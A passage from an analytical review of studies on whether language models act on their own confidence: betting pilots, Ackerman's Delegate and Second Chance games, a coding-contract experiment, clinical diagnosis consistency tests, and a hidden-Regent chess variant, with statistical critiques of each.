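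Some of the rise may come from the order of the rounds. The bettors' accuracy went from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the fourth, as they learned which models were weak. Their average balance more than quadrupled before the fourth round, so they could also stake more. Even if stakes had been random within each round, larger bets would have been right more often. This could account for much of the difference between 74% and 89%, but not for the 98.8%, which is well above the average accuracy of any round.

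The balances offer a cleaner test because they allow a comparison within a single round. In the first round of its first run, Qwen got 76.7% of its predictions right. Equal stakes would have raised its balance to at most 1.53 million, but it finished the round with about 2.0 million. A balance can double at even odds only if almost all the coins staked are on correct predictions, so Qwen must have staked very little on the ones it got wrong. Grok was also right 76.7% of the time in the first round of its first run, but it finished with 1.5 million, about what equal stakes would have produced. How informative the stakes are therefore seems to depend on the model.

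In another run, Qwen bet one coin on each prediction in the first round, so the size of its bets did not distinguish the 70% it got right from the rest.

It is also unclear how much the stakes reflect judgements about individual questions. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, more than the bettors managed on average. One Mistral run nearly did this, predicting that three of the strong models would get every question right and that both weak models would get every question wrong. A bettor's larger bets could be right more often than its smaller ones just because it staked more on the strong models. But the largest bets were right more often than the strong models' average of 94%, which suggests that the bettors also took some account of the questions. Todasco reports that Qwen reserved its large bets for easy questions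 put to strong models.

### Whether betting improved the predictions

In the control condition, the same three models made the same predictions without stakes, with instructions to be accurate. They were right 79.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% when they bet. With nine runs in each condition, the 2.4-point difference is not significant (p = 0.089, 95% interval about −0.4 to +5.2 points). The runs may not have been fully independent, since two of the Grok betting runs had identical accuracy in all four rounds.

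Models that bet improved by 12.0 points from the first round to the last, compared with 2.9 points for those that didn't (p = 0.011). Todasco suggests that a falling balance is a more noticeable signal than a wrong prediction. However, the betting models started 4.1 points behind, before either group had received feedback, and finished 4.9 points ahead. Nearly half of their extra improvement therefore made up for their worse start. The two prompts also differed in more than the stakes, since one addressed the model as a "careful forecaster" and the other as an "expert gambler".

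### Ranking confidence without measuring it

Stakes can put predictions in order of confidence without showing how confident the model is in any of them. At even odds, the Kelly rule says to stake the fraction f = 2p − 1 of one's capital, so the belief behind a single bet is

p = (1 + f) / 2.

A Kelly bettor who stakes 40,000 coins from a balance of 1,000,000, or 4%, believes they have a 52% chance of being right. Yet bets above 40,000 were right 99% of the time. A Kelly bettor who was 99% confident would have staked 980,000 coins. The rules of the game did not allow the models to bet like this, so their small stakes do not show that they were hugely underconfident.

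The maximum stake was 100,000, or 10% of the starting balance, so no first-round bet could imply a belief above 55%, however sure the model was.

The simultaneous bets further distort the confidence inferred from the stakes, since 150 stakes had to share one balance. Suppose a model thinks each prediction has an independent 80% chance of being right. Gains and losses largely even out over so many bets, so the Kelly strategy is to divide nearly the whole balance equally, at about 6,667 coins per prediction. The best stake would be about the same if the model were 95% sure of every prediction, and the formula for a single bet would give 50.3% in both cases. The model has a reason to vary its stakes only if it is more confident in some predictions than in others.

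A model that maximised expected profit would use even less of the scale. In the first round it would stake the maximum on its nine or ten most confident predictions and one coin on each of the others. This strategy is arguably what the prompt's instruction to maximise the final balance implies. The stake would then show only whether a prediction was in that top group.

Because the balance grows, the same stake implies a different belief in each round. The average balance was 4.3 million by the start of the fourth round, so a stake of 40,000 coins was less than 1% of it and implied a belief of 50.5%. The table pools these bets with those from the first round. Dividing each stake by the balance at the time, or ranking the stakes within each round, would remove this problem but not the other two.

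Real bettors also hold back for reasons that have little to do with any one bet. Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because his estimates could be wrong, according to *KellyBench*, a test of how well models bet on football (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026). In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010), thirteen people judged whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum on being right. When the larger sum rose from £1 to £10, they chose it less often after correct judgements, although they were just as good at recognising the words. Their bets changed because they disliked losing money, so anyone using the bets to measure their confidence would have seen a drop that may not have happened.

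Earlier wins and losses can have a similar effect. *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, another study of people, found that bets rose after losing streaks but confidence ratings did not. Language models may behave similarly. In the slot-machine games of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), models that could vary their bets staked a growing share of their balance as the game went on, and some raised their bets sharply after a loss to win the money back. Todasco's bettors never finished a round with less than they started with, so the pilot offers little evidence of how losses would have affected them.

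A developer could still convert stakes into probabilities by checking them against graded questions, and then treat any bet above 40,000 as 99% reliable. The conversion would hold only for the same bettor, cap, starting balance and number of bets. With 300 predictions per round instead of 150, the model would have to halve its average stake even if its confidence stayed the same.

Todasco argues that betting provides, without extra effort, a useful confidence signal that a plain yes or no lacks. But a plain yes or no is an easy baseline to beat. The pilot neither asked the models for probabilities nor recorded token probabilities, so it can't show whether stakes rank predictions better than stated probabilities would. The models also bet on other models' answers rather than their own, and they may judge the two differently.

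In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected both stakes and stated probabilities for 104 football matches. The correlation between the stake and the model's confidence in its pick was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. Claude's negative correlation is not necessarily inconsistent, because the bets were at bookmakers' odds and Claude staked more on unlikely results that it considered underpriced. But its stakes would be a poor way to rank its confidence, since larger stakes tended weakly to go with lower confidence.

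## Delegating a question to a teammate

A model can also act on uncertainty by delegating a question to a teammate. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models delegate the questions they are likely to get wrong. (Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own mental states.) The design borrows from research on animals, which can't state their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. Ackerman distrusts stated confidence because a model may have learned from human text how much confidence a question normally calls for, and may repeat that level without using any information about its own knowledge.

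### The Delegate Game

Each model first answered every question by itself in a baseline test. There were 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The 17 models were released between early 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and August 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1). They got 30% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right and 9% to 42% of the short-answer ones.

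The prompt for the Delegate Game opens with 50 other questions from the same set. It normally includes the model's own baseline answers without grades. For the teammate, it includes only the grades, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. The model then gets a new question and either answers it or replies "T" to delegate it. Its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. A correct answer counts the same whoever gives it, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. Ackerman simulated the teammate and varied its accuracy.

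If the model would answer a question correctly with probability p and its teammate with probability t, the model should delegate when p is below t to maximize the expected number of correct answers.

In one case, Grok 3 was asked for the date of an update to the video game Terraria. In the baseline test it had answered "May 16, 2011" with an average token probability of 0.74. Its teammate had answered 5 of the 50 earlier questions correctly, so the teammate's accuracy, t, was 0.10. If 0.74 was Grok's chance of being right, delegating lowered the team's expected number of correct answers by 0.64. Grok delegated anyway, while writing that it had little confidence in its teammate and would have answered May 16, 2011. The token probability may overstate Grok's chance of being right on a free-form answer, but answering was the better choice if that chance was above 0.10.

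A team that delegates well can score higher than either member alone. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, while its teammate has a 50% chance on all of them. Each would score 50% alone, but the team scores 65% if the model delegates the questions it is less likely to get right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team scored substantially lower than its better member.

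### The link to correctness and token probabilities

Ackerman compared the decisions with two measures from the baseline test. One was whether the model had answered the question correctly. The other, for multiple-choice questions and models that return token probabilities, was the entropy of the probabilities p_i of the answer options:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

Entropy is high when the probability is spread out. Four options at 0.25 each have an entropy of 2 bits, while one option at 0.97 and three at 0.01 have an entropy of 0.24 bits.

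Partial correlations show how closely each measure is linked to delegation after accounting for a set of control variables. For correctness, the highest correlation across all models and question sets was 0.3, and few models showed a significant correlation on all four sets. For entropy, most models showed a significant correlation on both multiple-choice sets, and the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. Neither measure's correlation with delegation differed significantly between factual and scientific questions.

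These values look low partly because the confidence signal itself is weak. In the baseline test, the token probability of the chosen answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and delegates the half it is least sure of. If its confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 and is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, its decisions would have a correlation of only about 0.37 with correctness. So a model with a measured correlation of 0.3 may be using a mediocre signal fairly well.

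Entropy also differs from correctness when a model is firmly wrong. If the option at 0.97 is wrong, entropy is very low although the model will almost never be right. This matters even for models trained to predict their own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models to estimate, before answering, the probability they would give to the correct option. The estimates tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant topics they mostly tracked how concentrated the model's answers were. For one model on unfamiliar medical topics, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. Delegation may work similarly, with models keeping the questions on which their answer is settled, even when it is wrong. This is only an analogy, because Ackerman's models had no such training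 in the experiment.

Newer models generally showed stronger links than older ones. The trend was significant for entropy, and for correctness on every set except the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. However, Ackerman ordered the models roughly by overall capability, so the effects of age and ability can't be separated. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did worse than their place in that order suggests. Thinking modes weakened the link with entropy, probably because token probabilities barely vary after written reasoning.

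### What the difficulty controls remove

A model could delegate well without consulting its own knowledge if it recognised hard questions by their appearance. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the human difficulty rating in GPQA, the type of answer in SimpleQA, the length of the question and the share of characters that aren't letters. For models with token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The correlations of 0.3 and nearly 0.5 already account for these variables.

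*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same project, reports correlations between delegation and baseline correctness without controls. The highest was 0.32, close to the highest value with controls, although the two analyses cover different sets of models. The controls may make so little difference because many of the cues models respond to are poor guides to whether they will answer correctly. A cue can create a false link between delegation and correctness only if it predicts both. In *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, the project's first interim report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although it was about as accurate on those as on the rest. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation in the final study, models delegated more where they were more accurate. Several models, for example, delegated more of the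 questions with numerical answers, on which they did better than average.

In the first interim report, the links on GPQA mostly remained after the controls. Among the successful models, the odds of delegating were 2.25 to 5.12 times as high for questions they had got wrong as for questions they had got right. With odds 5.12 times as high, a model that delegates 20% of the questions it had got right would delegate 56% of otherwise similar questions it had got wrong. The evidence was weaker on short-answer SimpleQA. The link between Grok 3's delegation and entropy disappeared after the controls. The link between Sonnet's delegation and correctness remained only when the prompt also included grades for Sonnet's earlier answers, and those grades are a clue about which questions it finds hard.

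The answer format can also lead a model to delegate without assessing its confidence, because "T" and the letters A to D are alternatives for the same token. Suppose "T" always has a weight of 1.0. If the four letters have weights of 3.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the model answers. If doubt spreads the same total evenly, at 0.9 each, "T" has the highest weight and the model delegates. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which selected models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The link with entropy weakened but generally remained.

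### Reluctance to delegate

Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, so they took its record into account. But some hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others, such as Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, delegated too much. OpenAI's models had a significant bias towards answering themselves in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, and Ackerman suspects that training on human feedback caused it.

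For models with token probabilities, Ackerman measures the distance between p and t for every mistaken choice. He adds up the distances for questions the model should have delegated, then separately for questions it should have answered. The bias is the first total minus the second, divided by their sum. A score of +1 means that the model's only mistakes were keeping questions, and −1 means that its only mistakes were delegating them. Grok's choice on the Terraria question would add 0.64 to the second total.

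GPT-5 doesn't return token probabilities, so its bias has to be estimated with a cruder formula based on baseline errors. A model that is right half the time and equally unsure of every question should never delegate to a teammate who is right 40% of the time, but this formula gives it a positive score, which counts as overconfidence. A model can also have a good reason to keep a hard question. If it has a 25% chance of answering correctly and expects the question to be hard for its teammate too, it may put the teammate's chance at 20%, even though the teammate averages 40%. Neither point explains why a model would answer questions itself when its teammate has made no mistakes.

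Reluctance to delegate also makes the link between delegation and correctness look weaker. Suppose a model would get half the questions wrong and delegates only 5% of them, all ones it would have got wrong. Every delegation is well chosen, but the correlation between delegating and being wrong is only 0.23. The second interim report treats this correlation as a measure of how well a model uses its confidence signal, largely independent of how readily it delegates, but the example shows that the correlation depends on both.

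### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

The controls cover only the features that Ackerman thought to measure. Models may have learned in training which kinds of question language models tend to get wrong, and may delegate those. Ackerman accepts this possibility, but argues that models from many developers succeed, including on obscure facts that they are unlikely to have been trained for. This is evidence against special training for the task, but weaker evidence against a general sense of difficulty, which every developer's models could learn from similar text.

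Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, provide evidence that models share a sense of which problems are difficult. They asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve particular problems. On factual questions, a single scale of difficulty common to all the models accounted for most of the pattern in the answers, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. When one model answered yes and another answered no, the first was only slightly more likely to do better on the problem, and this advantage disappeared after adjusting for the models' overall accuracy. Yes-or-no answers are the coarsest form of stated confidence, so a model's decision to delegate could still draw on something more specific to that model.

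Models do seem to have some information about their own correctness that other models lack, at least on factual questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. The two approaches did about equally well overall, but the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Where they differed, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the result doesn't show that a model uses the extra information when it makes a decision.

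Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone can't establish introspection in the strong sense of a separate process that monitors the model's own computation. They re-examined two experiments, neither of which was the Delegate Game. In one, classifiers that had only the input matched the models' apparent self-knowledge. In a rough version of this check in the first interim report, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw Sonnet's graded record and guessed which new questions Sonnet would get right. Its guesses helped predict when Sonnet would delegate, but Sonnet's baseline results still added predictive information.

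A stricter test would control for how the other 16 models did on the same question. If Grok's entropy still predicted its delegation, shared difficulty would be a much weaker explanation. Ackerman's baseline tests already contain most of the data needed.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other experiment tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman gives the model a multiple-choice or short-answer question from the baseline test again, without showing its earlier answer. He tells the model that this answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and that it must give a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

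Answers can also change just because the prompt is different. In the control version, the prompt says that the response was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again, which gives it no reason to avoid its earlier answer. The score compares the two rates of change:

normalised lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 40% of its answers in the game and 20% in the control, its lift is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25. Perfect anticipation gives a lift of 1, and the best models in the study reached only about 0.5.

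Ackerman calls this self-modelling because the model must predict which answer it would give, and its confidence doesn't identify that answer. Similarly, someone with a name on the tip of their tongue may be sure they know it but be unable to produce it. The models also ranked differently than they did in the Delegate Game, which suggests that the two tasks require separate abilities.

A model might change its answer by choosing at random, picking something implausible or making its choices noisier. To check for this, the second interim report measured how entropy changed and how often changed answers went to the option that had been second most likely in the baseline test. Random switching would pick that option a third of the time.

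| Model | Second choice, GPQA | Second choice, SimpleQA | Entropy change, GPQA | Entropy change, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |

All four models favoured their second choice, but added noise could help explain the changes in Gemini and Grok. In the final study, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

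A model told that an answer was incorrect may conclude that the obvious option is wrong and choose the next most plausible one, without considering what it said before. The checks don't rule out this strategy, because the model isn't told about an error in the control. A better comparison would be to tell the model that another test-taker's hidden answer was incorrect. If the model moved to its second choice just as often, the game would not be measuring self-modelling.

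### What stated confidence would add

Models don't state their confidence in the Delegate Game, but Ackerman reports a separate test of this in an appendix. Models with token probabilities rated their chance of getting a question right by choosing one of eight ranges, from below 5% to above 90%. In most cases, entropy was more closely related to delegation than to these ratings, while surface cues were more closely related to the ratings. Ackerman takes this as support for testing models' behaviour instead of asking them how confident they are.

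The comparison doesn't show whether models delegate the questions for which they state low confidence. If delegation and stated confidence each have a correlation of 0.4 with entropy, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.68 to 1. Comparing the two question by question would show how closely they agree. It would also show whether stated confidence helps predict delegation after accounting for token probabilities, as it helped predict abstention in some of Kumaran's tests.

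Stated confidence would also help explain why models are reluctant to delegate. As in RiskEval, it could distinguish models that overestimate their own chances of answering correctly from models that rate the teammate's chances higher but answer anyway.

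## Accepting contracts and making diagnoses

In the Delegate Game, models made decisions without stating a probability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for both a probability and a decision. The models mostly acted in line with their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

### Nine contracts

The models acted as software contractors. Each trial had nine contracts, and each contract offered a Python task from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming problems. The model earned $1 if its code passed all the tests and lost $1 if it failed any. Declining cost nothing. The model gave its likelihood of success as a percentage, then answered yes or no to the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code passed. It then saw its total profit and the next contract, with all the earlier ones still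 in the prompt.

Barkan and colleagues made sure that half the contracts were beyond the models' ability. They had every model attempt the tasks, then kept 271 that all of them solved and 193 that none did. Each trial had nine contracts, and the researchers ran one trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepts or declines every contract therefore makes no profit on average. One that accepts only the contracts it can solve would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

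The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked without hidden reasoning, because with it they could have solved the task before estimating their chances of success.

If a contract pays $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, accepting it is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 50%. Suppose a model states an 80% chance of success and accepts. The contract's expected value under that estimate is 0.80 − 0.20 = +$0.60. If the model solves only 40% of the tasks it rates at 80%, these contracts lose 0.60 − 0.40 = $0.20 on average. Accepting is rational given the model's estimate, but it loses money because the estimate is too high. A model that correctly estimates a 40% chance and accepts anyway also loses $0.20 on average, but its error is in the decision.

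| Stated chance | Actual success rate | Choice | Best by stated chance? | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | Accept | Yes | −$0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | Accept | No | −$0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | Decline | Yes | $0 |

### The fitted threshold

Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's threshold from its decisions instead of assuming it was 0.50. They grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, w, since a model might take different risks when it is ahead. For each group, they found the threshold p_T(w) that best separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones. Nearly all of each model's decisions matched these thresholds.

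The thresholds also yield a utility function u. At the threshold, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p_T(w) · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T(w)) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

The researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other utilities from there. If the threshold at zero profit is 0.60, then 0.60 + 0.40 · u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar then weighs 1.5 times as much as gaining one. Every model came out as risk-averse, meaning its thresholds were above 0.50.

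The paper counts it as further evidence of rationality that every utility function rose with profit. But the equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)] · [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

so each extra dollar adds utility whenever the thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Only the match between decisions and thresholds could have failed.

That match is a lenient test because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the decisions. A threshold of 0 perfectly fits a model that accepts everything, so a model that answered every RiskEval question at a penalty of 100 would pass. Some groups of decisions are also tiny. Only two of the 512 trials begin with eight solvable tasks, so a model can be offered at most two contracts while its profit is $8. Some threshold will nearly always fit two decisions. Since the payoffs never changed, the experiment also can't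 show whether a model would raise its threshold if failure cost more.

The prompt and reply format also make agreement more likely. The model writes its percentage immediately before its yes or no, and the prompt tells it to decline any contract on which it isn't confident. The result shows that models can make a decision that fits a number they have just written, but it is weaker evidence that the same number guides decisions made elsewhere.

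The models were told to maximise profit, so a model that states a 60% chance of success and declines the contract gives up an expected $0.20 by its own estimate. It may be avoiding risk, perhaps because of the prompt's repeated warnings about failure, or acting on a lower estimate than the one it states. Since the stated chances were inflated, a threshold above 0.50 also helped the models avoid some bad contracts.

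### What the models learned from failure

The models stayed overconfident even with experience, and on the ninth contract every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%. Some models did become much more selective. Claude Sonnet 3.5's stated chances had fallen only a little by the fifth contract, but it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. GPT-4.1's estimates and acceptance rate changed little, and its profit stayed near zero.

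The gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.71 and is normally distributed for both kinds of task. If the model accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones, it earns $0.04 per contract. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns $0.15 per contract, although its AUROC is still 0.71.

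Sonnet 3.5's decisions therefore changed more than its stated confidence did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Alternatively, the model may have learned from its failures to rely less on its own percentages but left them largely unchanged, so that they reflected little of what it had learned.

All the models also overestimated their success on the full BigCodeBench set, so the researchers' choice of tasks doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Working on a task didn't reliably correct it either. In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix real software faults with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chances after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

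### Diagnoses and probabilities from separate conversations

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*), Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a disease in one conversation and for a diagnosis of the same patient in another, so the models couldn't see one answer when giving the other. They didn't specify the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, but tested whether any set of penalties could reconcile a model's decisions with its probabilities.

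The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic. The heart data came from hospital records and the diabetes data from a US health survey. A paediatric expert built the probability models behind the fever and colic cases. The language models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each received 200 cases per task, five times. The decision prompt had two questions, first whether the model could make a decision and then which diagnosis it would give if it had to. A "no" to the first question counted as deferring.

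### The diagnosis must add nothing to the stated probability

The first condition is conditional independence, which means that among patients to whom a model gives the same probability of illness, its decisions must be unrelated to who is actually ill. Suppose that, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of heart disease, the model diagnoses the disease in 60% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Its decisions must then use information that is missing from the 30%. Fixed losses from missed diagnoses and false alarms can't explain this difference, because the same losses and the same probability apply to all these patients. Risk aversion and purely random variation in the choices can't explain it either.

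A statistical test rejected this condition for all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how large the violations were, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision from the stated probability, then added the true diagnosis as an input. The table shows how much the true diagnosis reduced the program's log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the decision the model made. An asterisk marks values that are not reliably above zero.

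| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Infant crying | 14.8% | 11.5% | 0.9%* | 0.6%* |
| Fever | 12.7% | 4.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2%* | −2.4%* | 12.3% |

The two analyses do not always agree. The statistical test estimates how much information the diagnosis adds, and its highest estimate was 0.42, for Llama on infant crying. If that were right, the diagnosis should have lowered the log-loss by at least a quarter, but the reduction was 0.6%. Estimators of this kind can be inaccurate when many values are tied, which is likely with round probabilities. The prediction program could also have missed a real pattern. Either way, the evidence that all 16 combinations fail is weaker than the evidence for the 12 clear cases in the table.

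Some of those failures may come from harmless noise in the stated probabilities. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same probability question, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's estimates for two patients would average 40% and 20%, but it happens to state 30% for both. Its decisions in a separate conversation are likely to reflect the difference between the patients, so they will contain information that the two stated numbers lack. Averaging the five stated probabilities for each patient would show how much of the violation comes from this noise. Miscalibration isn't the cause, since correcting the stated probabilities with isotonic regression didn't remove the violations.

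A wrong diagnosis might also do more harm to some patients than to others. For instance, a missed heart condition is more dangerous in someone older. The researchers therefore added the patient's description to both predictions. The true diagnosis still improved the prediction reliably in 12 of 16 combinations, although the improvement was 0.01% for DeepSeek-R1 on diabetes. They conclude that the patient's description doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

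That conclusion doesn't follow, because the models were given only the description, not the true diagnosis. Once a program has made full use of the description, adding the diagnosis can't improve its predictions of the models' decisions. If it does improve them, the program hasn't made full use of the description, perhaps because it had only 200 different cases per task to learn from. The comparison that includes the description therefore can't show whether differing costs are responsible, but the one without it is still a valid test of whether the stated probability contains everything relevant to the decision.

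### Choices must move in one direction

The second condition concerns how choices change as the stated probability rises. Suppose a model can only answer yes or no, and it diagnoses the disease in 10% of cases where it states a probability of 20%, in 60% of cases where it states 50%, and in 30% of cases where it states 80%. The rise from 10% to 60% makes sense if a diagnosis is more valuable when the patient is ill, but the fall to 30% makes sense only if it is less valuable then, so no single set of values for the outcomes can explain both.

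With three options, the general condition is called cyclic monotonicity. It means that swapping choices between cases can never raise the total expected utility. For a disease that is either present or absent, this reduces to a simple rule. Let d_a be how much better action a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let q_a(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model chooses a. There must be values of d_a, not all equal, for which

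m(p) = Σ q_a(p) · d_a

never falls as p rises. Suppose d is 1 for a diagnosis, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out. If a model makes these choices in 10%, 30% and 60% of cases at p = 0.30, then m is 0.25. If the shares are 30%, 20% and 50% at p = 0.60, m is 0.40, so the choices pass.

The published violation rates come from a stricter test that compares two options at a time. In the same example, among cases that end in deferring or ruling out, the share of deferrals falls from 33% at p = 0.30 to 29% at p = 0.60. The pairwise test would count this fall as a violation if it were statistically significant. The test assumes that a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the other two, an assumption that cyclic monotonicity does not require.

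Yamin and colleagues sorted the cases into bins by stated probability and counted the pairs of bins in which the choices shifted significantly in the wrong direction. Each cell gives the percentage of such pairs for diagnosing versus ruling out, diagnosing versus deferring, and deferring versus ruling out.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
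| Heart disease | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Infant crying | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| Fever | 0 / 0 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 30 | 0 / 10 / 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 0 | 50 / 33 / 0 |

When models chose between yes and no, only Llama on the diabetes task violated the condition. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations, though it failed the first condition on three of the four tasks. Its decisions changed in the right direction as its stated probabilities changed, but they still contained information that those probabilities lacked. The violation rates are coarse. Most are consistent with five bins, which give ten pairs, so a rate of 10% would mean a single violating pair.

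Half the combinations had a violation that involved deferring. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because the model was asked whether it *could* make a decision, not whether deciding was worth the risk. A model might give two patients the same 30% chance and defer only on the one whose description contains little information. That would be sensible, but the stated probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

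### What passing would not prove

A model can pass both tests without using its stated probabilities. For example, a model passes if it states random numbers and makes random diagnoses, or if it always defers. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's choices meet both conditions, some utility-maximising agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same choices, but this doesn't show that the model is such an agent.

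Passing also doesn't show that a model's stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model passes with honest estimates between 0% and 70%, then adds 30 points to every number it states while making the same decisions. It still passes, because patients who had equal probabilities still do, and the order of the patients hasn't changed. Its decisions would just seem to follow a higher threshold.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether stated probabilities stayed the same when the prompt named a scoring rule. Llama's moved by about 22 points on average, while for the other models the change was about as large as the variation between repeated answers. The researchers treat this stability as a good sign, since a belief shouldn't depend on how it is scored. But one of the rules was absolute error, under which an honest report can score worse than a dishonest one. With a belief of 30%, reporting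 0.30 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 0 has one of 0.30, so a model that minimized its expected penalty would report 0. The stable answers suggest that these models mostly didn't adjust to the rule, much as RiskEval's models didn't adjust to the penalty.

### Confident captures in a game with a hidden king

The contract and clinical experiments mainly test whether a model's choices fit its beliefs. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs are accurate when it acts. It used a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent, the piece that secretly holds royal status. The king starts as the Regent. From the fourth turn, a player may secretly transfer the status to another piece, and may do so again after 15 more moves. In each reply, the model chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's Regent might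 be, with a probability for each, and the software recorded where the Regent actually was.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played 80 games against a fixed program. In 62 captures, it had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, and it was right once (0 of 22 in a first batch of games and 1 of 40 in a second). In the first batch, its Brier score at the moment of capture was 0.145, worse than the 0.020 it would have scored by giving every opposing piece the same probability. The high-confidence captures accounted for 99% of this difference.

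Captures are a biased sample, as Joshi acknowledges. The score of the uniform guess implies that only about 1% to 2% of all captures take the Regent. The rules also require a king that is still the Regent to escape from check, so a player can capture a king only after its owner has moved the royal status to another piece. A model that captures a king while still treating it as the Regent is therefore always wrong. Sorting the 62 captures by type of piece would show how many were of this kind.

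The task may also have been close to impossible. No method that Joshi tried, including a program with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess once the status could move. That excuses the model's failure to find the Regent but not its confidence. If nobody can tell which of twelve pieces is the Regent, the calibrated probability is about 8% for each.

Four other configurations did better, on far fewer captures.

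| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 (1.6%) | 0.3%–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 (14.3%) | 4.0%–39.9% |
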